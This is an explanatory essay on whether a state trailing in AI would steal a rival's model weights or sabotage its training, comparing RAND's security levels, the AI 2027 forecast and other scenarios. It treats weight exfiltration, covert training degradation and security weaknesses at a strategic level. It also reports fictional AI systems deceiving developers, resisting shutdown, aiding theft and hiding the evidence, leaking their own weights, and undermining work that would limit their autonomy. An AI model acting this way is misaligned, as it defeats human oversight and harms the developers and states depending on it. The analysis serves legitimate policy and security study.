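# Stealing a rival's AI model or sabotaging its training: how a lagging state might choose

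## What do stealing weights and sabotaging training each involve?

A state that trails a rival in advanced artificial intelligence can try to close the gap by stealing the rival's best model or by sabotaging the work that produces the next one. In most forecast scenarios where very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, the lagging state steals. In the best known of them, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals the most advanced American model early in 2027. A real state's choice would depend on what it gains from each option, how easily the victim would notice, what retaliation would follow, and what the state must already have to benefit. The leader here is the state whose projects have the most capable models, and the gap between the two states is measured in months of the leader's progress.

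### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple units with a number attached to each connection between units. These numbers are the model's weights. During training, software feeds the network an example, measures how far its output was from the right one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this with billions or trillions of examples. The weights store what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

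Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, they train the network on a very large and varied body of text, images and other data, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge that still needs refining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on narrower data and rewarding it for good answers, such as correct mathematical results or working code. This stage takes less computing but a lot of labour, and it accounts for a growing share of recent improvement.

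A long computation of this sort, run on thousands of chips, is called a training run. The chips and their power supply are called the developer's compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, acquiring the compute, data and specialists to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Hardware faults are routine in runs of this size, so developers save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at intervals. When machines fail, the team loads the last good checkpoint and loses only the work done since. Checkpoints matter to a thief as well as to a saboteur, because a thief could copy one, though the model's training would be unfinished.

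A model's finished weights are expensive to produce, but they are just a file. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the security supplement to *AI 2027*, assumes that a frontier model's file measured 1 or 2 terabytes in December 2024 (two versions of the same table differ), grows to 10 terabytes by April 2027, and shrinks to 5 by the end of that year as automated research makes models more efficient. Dean also assumes one byte per weight, so a terabyte holds about a trillion weights. A file of this size fits on a single large hard drive, though it is awkward to move out of a guarded data centre unnoticed.

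Stealing a model's weights means copying them, which leaves the original unchanged, so the leader can keep selling access to its model and training a successor. The leader may not know that a second copy exists, and it cannot take the copy back.

### What a state can take

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, singled out weights because they combine everything that is hard to assemble in AI development: the compute, the training data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. To use the stolen model, the thief needs only enough chips to run it and a description of its architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fill in. It may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights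 themselves. The owner's usage limits and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly.

Algorithmic secrets are a different kind of asset, consisting of unpublished knowledge of how to train models well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on this subject, includes in this category new architectures, ways of cleaning data, post-training techniques and tricks for running models cheaply. According to the report, better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

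A rival that steals a secret method does not get a model it can run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterward. A good secret can therefore stay useful longer than any single set of weights. It also demands more of the rival, which needs compute, data and engineers to apply it.

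Secrets are tiny compared with weights, and some fit into a short conversation. Dean assumes the defender must guard the most important 10 kilobytes of text from the past month, perhaps four typed pages, and counts the defence as broken if a tenth of it leaks. Dean compares 1 kilobyte of secrets a month with 2 terabytes of weights and calls the difference roughly a millionfold, but on those figures it is closer to two billionfold. A limit on how much data can leave a building therefore does little to protect a secret that an employee can memorise. Dean supposes that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to such knowledge.

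A state can also gain some of a model's abilities from its outputs, without stealing the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a more powerful "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over doing it to a competitor's model, which the major model companies now forbid in their terms of service. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of drawing billions of tokens (fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies judged it likely that the Chinese government was aware of this, but acknowledged that distillation itself is a legitimate research technique. The economics paper *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had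 made a similar complaint against three of the six companies earlier that year.

Of these methods, distillation gives a lagging state the least complete copy. The state trains its own model on the answers of the leader's model, so it can learn only what those answers reveal, and it must supply the computing power for training. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. If the leader keeps its best system for internal use, a rival that wants that system has to break in or recruit an insider.

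### What a state can disrupt

Sabotage, unlike theft, doesn't involve taking anything. The two main kinds are sabotage meant to look like an ordinary failure and sabotage whose effect is immediately obvious.

Covert degradation is one way to sabotage training. The attacker introduces a fault that slows a training run or makes the resulting model worse, while the engineers look for an innocent explanation. Dean expects rival states to begin this way, since a fault that stays in place can delay a project for weeks or months. Checkpoints help less than they seem to, because those saved after the fault began may also contain it. The team has to work out when the fault began, and may then have to go back to a much earlier checkpoint.

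Overt cyber disruption stops computers or destroys data, and the victim notices immediately. The interruption may be severe, but engineers can begin repairs, and an intact checkpoint limits how much of the training run they lose. In Dean's forecast, the two sides become more willing to attack openly as tension between them rises.

Physical damage is harm to the buildings, chips or power supply that training depends on. A saved copy of the weights does not replace a wrecked power transformer, so the length of the delay depends on whether spare equipment is available and how long construction takes. Dean's estimates cover cyberattacks, not physical damage.

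Dean measures the effect of sabotage as a slowdown, the share of a project's research speed that the attack removes. If AI assistance would let a project do research at ten times the unaided pace (a research speed multiplier of 10) and sabotage holds it to nine times, the slowdown is 10 per cent. Some strategists propose a deterrence regime based on the threat of such attacks, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any bid for AI dominance with sabotage.

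### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How hard it would be to steal a model's weights depends on the attacker and the defender. Most later work, including Dean's forecast, uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should withstand attacks of the matching class and all weaker ones. The figures below are RAND's, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

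| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Budget for the operation | People | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | up to $1,000 | 1 | several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | up to $10,000 | 1 | several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | up to $1 million | about 10 | several months |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | up to $10 million | about 100 | a year |
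| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | about 1,000 | years |

Besides their budgets, the state attackers in classes 4 and 5 have legal cover at home and access to communications networks, and those in class 5 also have infrastructure that their governments have built up over decades. Class 3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders. Insiders have far less money but start with access, and RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same.

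The top two classes matter in a contest between states. RAND estimated that the most cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, while class 5 covers only the handful that such a country values most. A state that believed its future depended on catching up in AI would presumably put stealing or sabotaging the leader's best model in that handful. RAND defines protection against class 5 more cautiously than protection against the lower classes. It describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most class 5 operations, while systems at lower levels "can likely" thwart the classes they are meant to stop.

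These levels rest on expert judgment, which is weakest for the highest levels. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, who agreed much more closely about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do. RAND added that states keep many of their methods secret for years, so the public record probably understates their abilities.

Dean adapted the scale for forecasting. A project reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal them within two months. Dean placed startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 2 at the end of 2024. Dean scores secrets separately, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give them their own levels, since a company might guard its weights at level 4 and its research knowledge at level 2.

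None of this measures resistance to sabotage, because RAND's report covers only theft. It sets aside a model's integrity (whether someone has tampered with it) and availability (whether its owner can still use it). The report's attacker classes still apply reasonably well to sabotage, since a team of 1,000 people with $1 billion would be formidable at either task, but its defences apply only in part. Strict control over who can reach the weights should hinder saboteurs as well as thieves, but limiting how much data can leave a building doesn't protect its power lines. A leader could therefore be well protected against theft and still be exposed to disruption.

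### How each choice changes the gap

Theft and sabotage can both narrow the gap between a lagging state and the leader. Stealing weights improves the lagging state's AI, while the leader keeps what it has. Sabotaging training only sets the leader back, so both states end up with less capable AI than they would after a theft.

If a state six months behind the leader steals the leader's best model and can run it, it immediately gains abilities it would otherwise have reached six months later. The leader's next model still arrives on schedule, so the gap opens again unless the thief can improve on what it took. Sabotage slows the leader but doesn't immediately improve the lagging state's own best model. If the lagging state halts the leader's progress for two months and keeps advancing at the leader's usual pace, the gap falls to four months. To catch up by sabotage alone, it would have to halt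 the leader's progress for the full six months.

A state that steals a model gains on every country that lacks it, including third parties. If it sabotages the leader's training instead, it alone bears the risk of the attack, but every other country behind the leader also benefits.

The choice therefore depends largely on what the lagging state wants. A state that wants advanced AI for its own economy, armed forces or research won't get it through sabotage. If it fears that the leader will soon build something no other state can counter, stealing a copy of today's model would not delay that.

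## What do short-timeline scenarios have the lagging state do, and what reasons do their authors give?

*AI 2027* gives the most detailed answer, following a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Its authors present the story as a forecast and say they don't recommend the choices in it. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match humans at all kinds of tasks, though their median dates were somewhat later. They also warned that the story is less well grounded after the end of 2026, because from 2027 AI greatly speeds up AI research and the effects compound. The theft of OpenBrain's model happens early in that less certain period.

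### China's one chance to steal

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. It uses smuggled chips, old chips, and domestic chips that are about three years behind the best. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. China's leader, who had long distrusted software companies, now commits the state to AI. He starts to merge the country's AI research into one collective under DeepCent and orders a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

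OpenBrain also uses its own models to do research, which gives it an advantage over China that more chips would not remove. Early in 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its methods 50 per cent faster than people could unaided. A state with weaker models gets less of this help and falls further behind. The main reason the authors give for theft is that Agent-1's weights would speed up China's own research by nearly 50 per cent, helping it catch up.

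Chinese spies already routinely pass on algorithmic secrets. The weights are harder to steal because OpenBrain protects them at RAND's security level 3, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not a determined state. China's hackers believe they can steal the weights with help from spies, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The leaders must decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it.

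China waits, which is a reasonable bet on the story's own figures. Agent-1 made research 50% faster than it would have been unaided. By January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, can triple the unaided pace, a gain four times as large. If nothing else mattered, the later attempt would be worth more as long as its chance of success was more than a quarter of the earlier one's. But waiting also means losing several months in which China could have been using Agent-1, so the later attempt needs a better chance than that.

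China's leaders debate when to steal, but the authors don't show them comparing theft with sabotage of a training run. Some Party members do discuss cancelling the West's advantage in chips by blockading or invading Taiwan, the home of TSMC, which still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips a year later in the story.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, who are most interested in its ability to hack. China's leaders also recognise the model's importance and order its theft. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer with unmistakable signs of a state operation, and OpenBrain tells the White House.

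Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. Its spies regularly obtain American algorithmic secrets, but Russia has no serious AI project to use them in.

### The leader is the first to attempt serious sabotage

The American president retaliates with cyberattacks meant to sabotage DeepCent, so the first large sabotage attempt in the story comes from the leading state. In the accompanying security forecast, Dean expects some minor attempts to corrupt training data in 2026, but serious attacks by both sides only in 2027, especially after the theft.

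The American attacks do no serious immediate damage. By then 40 per cent of China's AI compute is at Tianwan, where DeepCent has cut connections to outside networks and split its staff into groups that each know only their own part of the work. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, while DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

China had prepared for such an attack well before it stole anything. Dean expects it to begin hardening its data centres in 2026, chiefly because it fears that the United States will sabotage them. American companies meanwhile improve their security to protect their lead from theft. Because China starts early and decides to gather its work in one place, it reaches the highest level of protection for weights a few months before the United States does.

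Sabotage makes sense for the leader here because DeepCent has no better model for the Americans to steal. They can't take back China's copy of Agent-2, but they can still try to slow China's use of it. Their AI models are also much better at hacking, which is why Dean has China's own attacks on American projects achieve little. On this view, a state that falls behind has more reason to slow its rival but is less able to do so. Chinese cyberattacks have no visible effect on OpenBrain up to October 2027, when the story splits into two endings.

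China does have a slower way to hold OpenBrain back. Chinese and Russian propaganda accounts have spent years trying to turn the American public against AI. In October, when a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its developers, these accounts help feed the backlash. If public anger forced Washington to halt the project, China would get the delay that its hackers had failed to produce.

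### Where the theft leaves China by August 2027

Six months after the theft, DeepCent is using an adapted Agent-2 and is two months behind OpenBrain. Its research speed multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. China has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent now uses almost all of it. OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent, and all American companies together have 70 per cent. DeepCent still progresses at only about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

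After the theft, China is two months behind instead of six, but it has more research to catch up on because AI now speeds up OpenBrain's work much more. In 2026, with a multiplier of about 1.5, six months of OpenBrain's work on methods equal about nine months of unaided research. By June 2027 the multiplier is 10, so two months of work equal at least 20 months of unaided research. Officials on both sides have come to believe that a small lead in AI could soon become a decisive military one.

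China also loses its last spy in OpenBrain, whom American investigators catch by wiretapping employees. The spy has already passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but from then on China must train its own models, while tighter American export rules make chips harder to get.

Chinese officials disagree about what to do next. The doves want to try harder to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting people into a data centre, while the hawks want action against Taiwan. That would slow the leader by cutting off future chips, but existing American data centres would keep running. Because OpenBrain makes a year's progress in methods every two weeks or so, a shortage of new chips might take effect too late. China also proposes an arms control treaty, but American diplomats don't take it up.

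The White House also considers transferring other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute to 50 per cent, and asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Such attacks come up again in October, when some researchers want to stop using Agent-4 because they suspect it of deceiving them. Their opponents reply that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Sabotage would therefore serve partly to give the leader more time for safety work.

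### Why China steals only once

The authors nearly had China steal a second model. In a forum discussion after publication, Dean called the theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 very plausible and said that leaving it out had been a "toss up". He remembered two main reasons for that choice. OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China also stayed only two or three months behind through 2027, so a second copy would help it too little to justify the extra cost.

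The story illustrates the first argument with Agent-3, a model of about 10 terabytes. OpenBrain closes many of the high-capacity internet connections out of its data centres, so a theft like the first one would take more than three months. OpenBrain's models improve so fast that the stolen copy would be well out of date when it arrived.

Dean's second argument is weaker, because it counts the gap in calendar months. In the story's figures for August 2027, a project with a multiplier of 25 is two months ahead of one with a multiplier of 10. A newer model might be very valuable to China, as the doves in the story evidently think, even if a shortage of chips kept China from matching OpenBrain's speed.

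One person who commented on the draft before publication also disagreed with the outcome. They thought China would probably have stolen a second model, because developers were moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from post-training, and a smaller file is easier to get past a limit on outgoing data.

Dean was more doubtful about the treatment of sabotage, which he called "under-explored". The team had assumed, without much confidence, that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out. Dean did not know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. He thought that if attackers did, the story could change quite a bit, with both projects slowed down as in the MAIM proposal.

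That assumption is hard to reconcile with Dean's forecast, in which, by December 2027, American attacks slow DeepCent's research by 40 per cent and Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain's by 5 per cent. Such unequal slowdowns would widen the gap. If the figures are right, a lagging state has good reason to avoid a contest of sabotage. But they depend on the side with the better AI also being better at sabotage, which may not hold for an attack by an insider or on a power line. "AI 2027" examines theft much more closely than sabotage, so its story is only weak evidence that a lagging state would prefer theft.

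### What happens in other scenarios

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has three American companies within a month of one another and DeepCent more than six months behind. China steals Agent-2 early in 2027, as it does in *AI 2027*, but in October it also takes Agent-4. Agent-4 has aims of its own, expects OpenBrain to shut it down, and does much of the company's security work, so it lets the next Chinese attempt succeed and covers the tracks. The Americans never notice. By November China is ahead for the first time, but the stolen model is secretly working against its new owners as well.

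The sabotage in this scenario comes from countries with no hope of catching up. After Agent-4 publishes its own weights, more than a dozen governments, including Russia, Iran and India, begin to use it. Some use it for cyberattacks to slow American AI development, and the United States responds with cyberattacks of its own. In December, Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran defends the strike as necessary to slow the United States down.

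These governments already have a powerful model, but they turn to sabotage because the American advantage in compute would still leave them behind. This is the clearest reason for sabotage in any of these scenarios. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and by the end of the year the main powers have agreed to pause AI development. It is hard to judge from this scenario how real governments would behave, because two hostile AI systems spend the autumn stirring up the conflict.

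*2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, because Chinese companies distil American models, rent restricted chips in foreign data centres and benefit from weak export controls. Nobody steals weights or sabotages training in either future. Chinese military hackers gain the ability to disrupt critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere, but Anthropic doesn't suggest that they would use it against AI projects.

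In Anthropic's view, Chinese companies have the talent, energy and data to compete but not the chips, so they copy the outputs of American models (distillation) and get hold of American hardware where they can. Federal prosecutors have already charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The paper concentrates on these routes partly because Anthropic wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, policies that would close them. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies the paper describes.

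Two sets of scenarios written for policymakers cover the subject more briefly. In Take-Off, the fastest-moving scenario in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the United States leads and a nationalised Chinese AI sector is close behind. The scenario mentions "persistent concerns" about illicit attempts to obtain AI technology but doesn't specify who is responsible or whether the target is model weights. The leading AI system, rather than a state, carries out sabotage by secretly undermining work that might limit its autonomy.

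*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a clearer case. In one ending of its Diplomacy scenario, the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty to license advanced AI. In 2032, after the members have allowed the release of more capable models, a country outside the treaty tries to steal a licensed company's weights. The cyberattack fails, but two blackmailed researchers have already given the country important algorithmic secrets. In the Plateau scenario, by contrast, AI progress stalls and the arms race becomes less urgent because policymakers no longer expect AI to provide a decisive military advantage.

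| Scenario | What the lagging side tries to take | Who sabotages AI development | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Agent-2's weights and algorithmic secrets | The United States, then both sides; China has little effect | China's weaker models slow its research; the United States retaliates for the theft |
| AI Futures Project | Agent-2's weights, then Agent-4's | Countries using Agent-4, including Iran; the United States in reply | China is over six months behind; the others lack the compute to keep up |
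| Anthropic | Model outputs and restricted chips | No one | Chinese companies have too little compute |
| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | AI technology, by unspecified illicit means | The leading AI system | States fear permanent disadvantage; the AI resists control |
| CFG, one ending of Diplomacy | Weights (the attempt fails) and algorithmic secrets | No one in this episode | The country is outside the treaty that governs advanced AI |

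All five scenarios include some attempt to copy the leader's AI or get at the technology behind it, but a state succeeds in stealing weights in only two, both written by the same group. In the two scenarios that follow the contest most closely, some lagging states sabotage the leader's AI development, either alongside theft or because a stolen or leaked model is not enough. Five scenarios are too few to show what forecasters in general expect.

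### Strategy or storytelling?

Theft may also be common in these scenarios because it suits a story. In *AI 2027*, it keeps DeepCent close enough to affect OpenBrain's decisions. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop using Agent-4 in the autumn because China is only two months behind. If DeepCent had started six months back and kept losing ground, a pause would have been much less risky and the central dilemma much weaker. Theft also gives a writer a definite event that is detected and that a president has to respond to, whereas successful covert sabotage might consist of engineers spending months on a fault they put down to bad luck.

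The authors' description of how they wrote the story is some evidence that they didn't choose the theft for dramatic effect. They wrote it one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. One of the five authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, rewrote the text to make it more engaging, which explains the style but not necessarily the plot.

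Alexander also argued, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, that the research supplements raise the scenario above a "cool story". This argument defends the theft better than it defends the limited role given to sabotage, because Dean's supplement examines in detail how well companies protect their weights and how that protection might improve. It discusses sabotage much more briefly, and Dean later described that part as under-explored.

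Some later scenarios borrow from the first, so they can't simply be counted as separate predictions of theft. For example, the AI Futures Project deliberately kept the timeline of *AI 2027* and changed two main assumptions, the number of leading American companies and Agent-4's willingness to accept being shut down. The theft of Agent-2 carries over almost unchanged. The second theft and the attacks by countries that can't catch up are more informative because they follow from the changed assumptions.

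The British Take-Off scenario also closely resembles *AI 2027*. Both include a leaked memo about an AI that resists control, a nationalised Chinese AI effort, limited access for America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and a victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack described as blind and defenceless. The British scenario therefore adds little independent support. The clearest attempt to steal model weights outside the AI Futures Project's own work is the failed one that CFG describes.

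Some evidence from outside the stories supports the theft they describe. Most of the security professionals in one of Dean's polls expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. But the question was whether a theft would happen, not whether sabotaging the next model would have served the thief better.

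## What does a lagging state gain from stolen weights?

A state that steals a finished model skips the most expensive part of building one, which is the final training run and the failed experiments that led up to it. It also saves the months this work takes. The copy's value then depends mainly on how many chips the state has and how soon the leader replaces the model. It also depends on how much of the same ability the state could have gained at less risk by distilling models the leader sells to the public.

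### What the thief can do with a copy

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run the model as it is. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, so a data centre large enough to train a model can run many copies at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates "millions" (cited in Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*). On that estimate, a state with a hundredth of the leader's training chips could still run tens of thousands of copies, once its engineers had adapted the model to their hardware.

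Each copy of the stolen model can do whatever the leader's model does well, such as writing software or looking for weaknesses in computer systems. The state can also retrain it. Post-training is comparatively cheap, so a state that could not have afforded the original training run may still be able to remove the model's refusals or teach it specialised military work.

Some of these uses are useful to the thief even if the model is soon out of date. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten cryptographic systems, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. If a stolen model could reproduce such a discovery, the thief might be able to read years of stored messages, even if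 a better American model were released a few months later.

In a race, faster research is probably the larger gain. Dean forecast that by December 2026 AI would let the leading American project do research at 2 times its unaided pace and the leading Chinese project at 1.5 times. If stealing the American model raised the Chinese project's pace from 1.5 to 2 times, it would finish in six months work that would otherwise have taken eight. This is an upper limit, because research also needs chips for experiments, which a stolen model doesn't supply.

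A state can also use the stolen model to train its own next model. Ord describes how a developer can have a strong reasoning model write large numbers of proofs and programs, keep the correct ones, and train its next model on them. A state that held the weights could do the same, asking as many questions as its chips allowed. It would also see all the reasoning text the model writes before it answers, which companies often hide from customers.

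### How fast the copy loses value

The money a thief saves shrinks quickly. According to figures Ord takes from the research group Epoch AI, better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of training a model to a given level about fourfold each year. If GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, as RAND's cited estimate suggests, a developer could match it for about $20 million a year later and about $5 million the year after that. A government in an arms race would worry more about time than about sums of this size, but the advantage from a stolen model also shrinks over time because the leader keeps working.

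The table shows Dean's estimates for *AI 2027* of the two fictional projects' research speed multipliers through the year after China steals Agent-2. The theft occurs between the first two rows.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent as a share of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

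DeepCent narrows the gap slightly just after the theft, then falls far behind. American sabotage explains part of this, but without it DeepCent's last figure would still be only about a third of OpenBrain's. These figures are a forecaster's assumptions, and Dean gives none for a DeepCent that never stole anything, so we can't tell from them how much worse it would have done. Still, even a forecaster who expects theft to succeed doesn't expect one stolen model to keep a rival level with the leader for long.

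Stolen weights come without the knowledge needed to build their successor. They don't include the training data, the training code, or any record of what the developer tried and abandoned. The lagging state's engineers can study the model and improve it with further training, but when the leader changes its methods, they have to work out the change themselves or steal that too.

Algorithmic secrets may be easier to steal than weights. Dean expected OpenBrain's security in December 2026 to be at level 3.3 for weights but only 2.4 for algorithmic secrets. Dean also expected that by then about 2,000 employees would have broad access to the company's recent discoveries and 20 of them would be leaking to China. A rival can also hire people who know the secrets. The two kinds of theft reinforce each other, since the weights give a state a strong model to apply the secrets to, and the secrets help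 it keep that model up to date.

### What it costs to run the copy

Ord gives the main argument that stolen weights may be worth less than they seem. For years, developers improved their models mostly by putting more computation into pre-training. From late 2024 they also began to let models "think" for longer, generating a lot of intermediate text before answering. This adds to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference.

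Ord's appendix offers a rough way to compare the two. The computation that a model uses over its lifetime is approximately

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training data, P the computation for post-training, d the number of questions the model answers, and I the number of tokens it generates for each answer. For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord takes N as a trillion, D as ten trillion and I as 1,000. If post-training is small, running the model overtakes training it once dI exceeds D, which happens after ten billion answers. Commercial frontier models apparently do tend to pass that point. A model that generates 100 times as many tokens per answer reaches it after only 100 million.

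Suppose that pre-training stopped growing at about GPT-4's level and all further progress came from models thinking longer before they answer. Stealing the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which falls every year. A thief who used the model as widely as its owner did would spend far more on running it than the theft had saved. And if each answer took a hundred times as much computation, the thief's data centre could handle only 1 per cent as many tasks at once.

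How much Ord's argument applies to a state depends on what the state wants the model for. An intelligence agency has no customers to serve, and at a million questions a day it would take more than three months to reach even the lower threshold. Automated research keeps many copies working around the clock on long problems, so the argument counts most against that use, which *AI 2027* treats as the main reason to steal.

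The argument also leaves out what the state would run instead, presumably a weaker model of its own that also costs money to run. By Ord's rule of thumb, multiplying inference by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying its pre-training by five. If the state's own model had a tenth of the leader's pre-training, it would have to generate about 27 times as many tokens to do equally well. The leader's model would be larger and need perhaps three times as much computing per token, so the stolen copy would still do the same work with roughly an eighth of the computing. For a state short of chips, better weights partly make up for missing hardware. The rule is very approximate, and Ord points out that many techniques for using more inference stop helping beyond a certain point. Where they do, the stolen weights are more attractive, because no amount of extra inference would let the weaker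 model catch up.

Developers can also use the extra inference during training, which puts its results into the weights, where a thief could copy them. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The developers then trained the network to predict what the search would find, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the network alone had a rating of 3,055, about that of a human professional, and with the search it reached 5,185, far above any human. Anyone who copied the finished network would have had professional-level play with almost no further computation.

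Ord is unsure whether the same cycle would work as well for language models, and doesn't discuss what it would mean for theft. But it seems to follow that a thief gains more if developers put their computation into training, and less if they leave users to supply it. Ord expected developers to do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a growing share of progress coming from post-training, which is some reason to think that weights remain well worth stealing.

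### How well companies guard their weights in late 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Faisal attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs but not a capable state. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that neither had fully reached level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at frontier AI companies, also puts them at roughly level 3.

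Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. But according to Faisal, Anthropic said in its own August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws as out of scope for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. Anthropic's objection may affect its exact score, but the company agrees that its defences are not built to stop a determined state.

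The two companies are slightly behind the forecast in *AI 2027*. Dean expected the leading American company to move from level 2.7 in December 2025 to 3.3 in December 2026, and so would have expected a score at or just below 3 by the middle of 2026 at the latest. The comparison is loose because Dean defines the levels more narrowly than RAND does. The difference between 3 and 3.3 matters little to a state attacker. In the story, China steals Agent-2 from a company at level 3, about the same level as the two real companies.

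Rosen recommends stronger security measures, including cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta notes that these would also slow the development of new models. So a lagging state may gain a little from the threat of theft even if it never steals any weights, since a leader that takes the threat seriously has to slow down somewhat.

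Security specialists expected this weakness to last. Dean reports a poll taken on 16 November 2024 at a workshop on AI security in Berkeley, where 27 of the 30 participants responded. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, 4 were neutral and 2 disagreed. Seventeen thought that no company would reach level 5 without government help and a law that required or strongly encouraged it. Fifteen doubted that the government could protect a whole frontier project to that standard within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion.

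The sample is small, and people who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried about theft than most. They also answered two years ago, before the companies had made much of their recent progress on security. Still, the poll's results match the newer assessments on the main point, that a state which tried hard enough would have a good chance of succeeding.

Outsiders have reportedly breached security at AI companies already. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model released only to a limited circle. Neither account describes a state copying a model's weights, though a state that had done so would have good reason to keep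 it secret.

### Does distillation make theft unnecessary?

A lagging state can get some of the benefits of stolen weights through distillation, which means querying the leader's models and training its own on the answers. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said it significantly shortened their development times and lowered their training costs. The advisory's summary doesn't quantify either saving.

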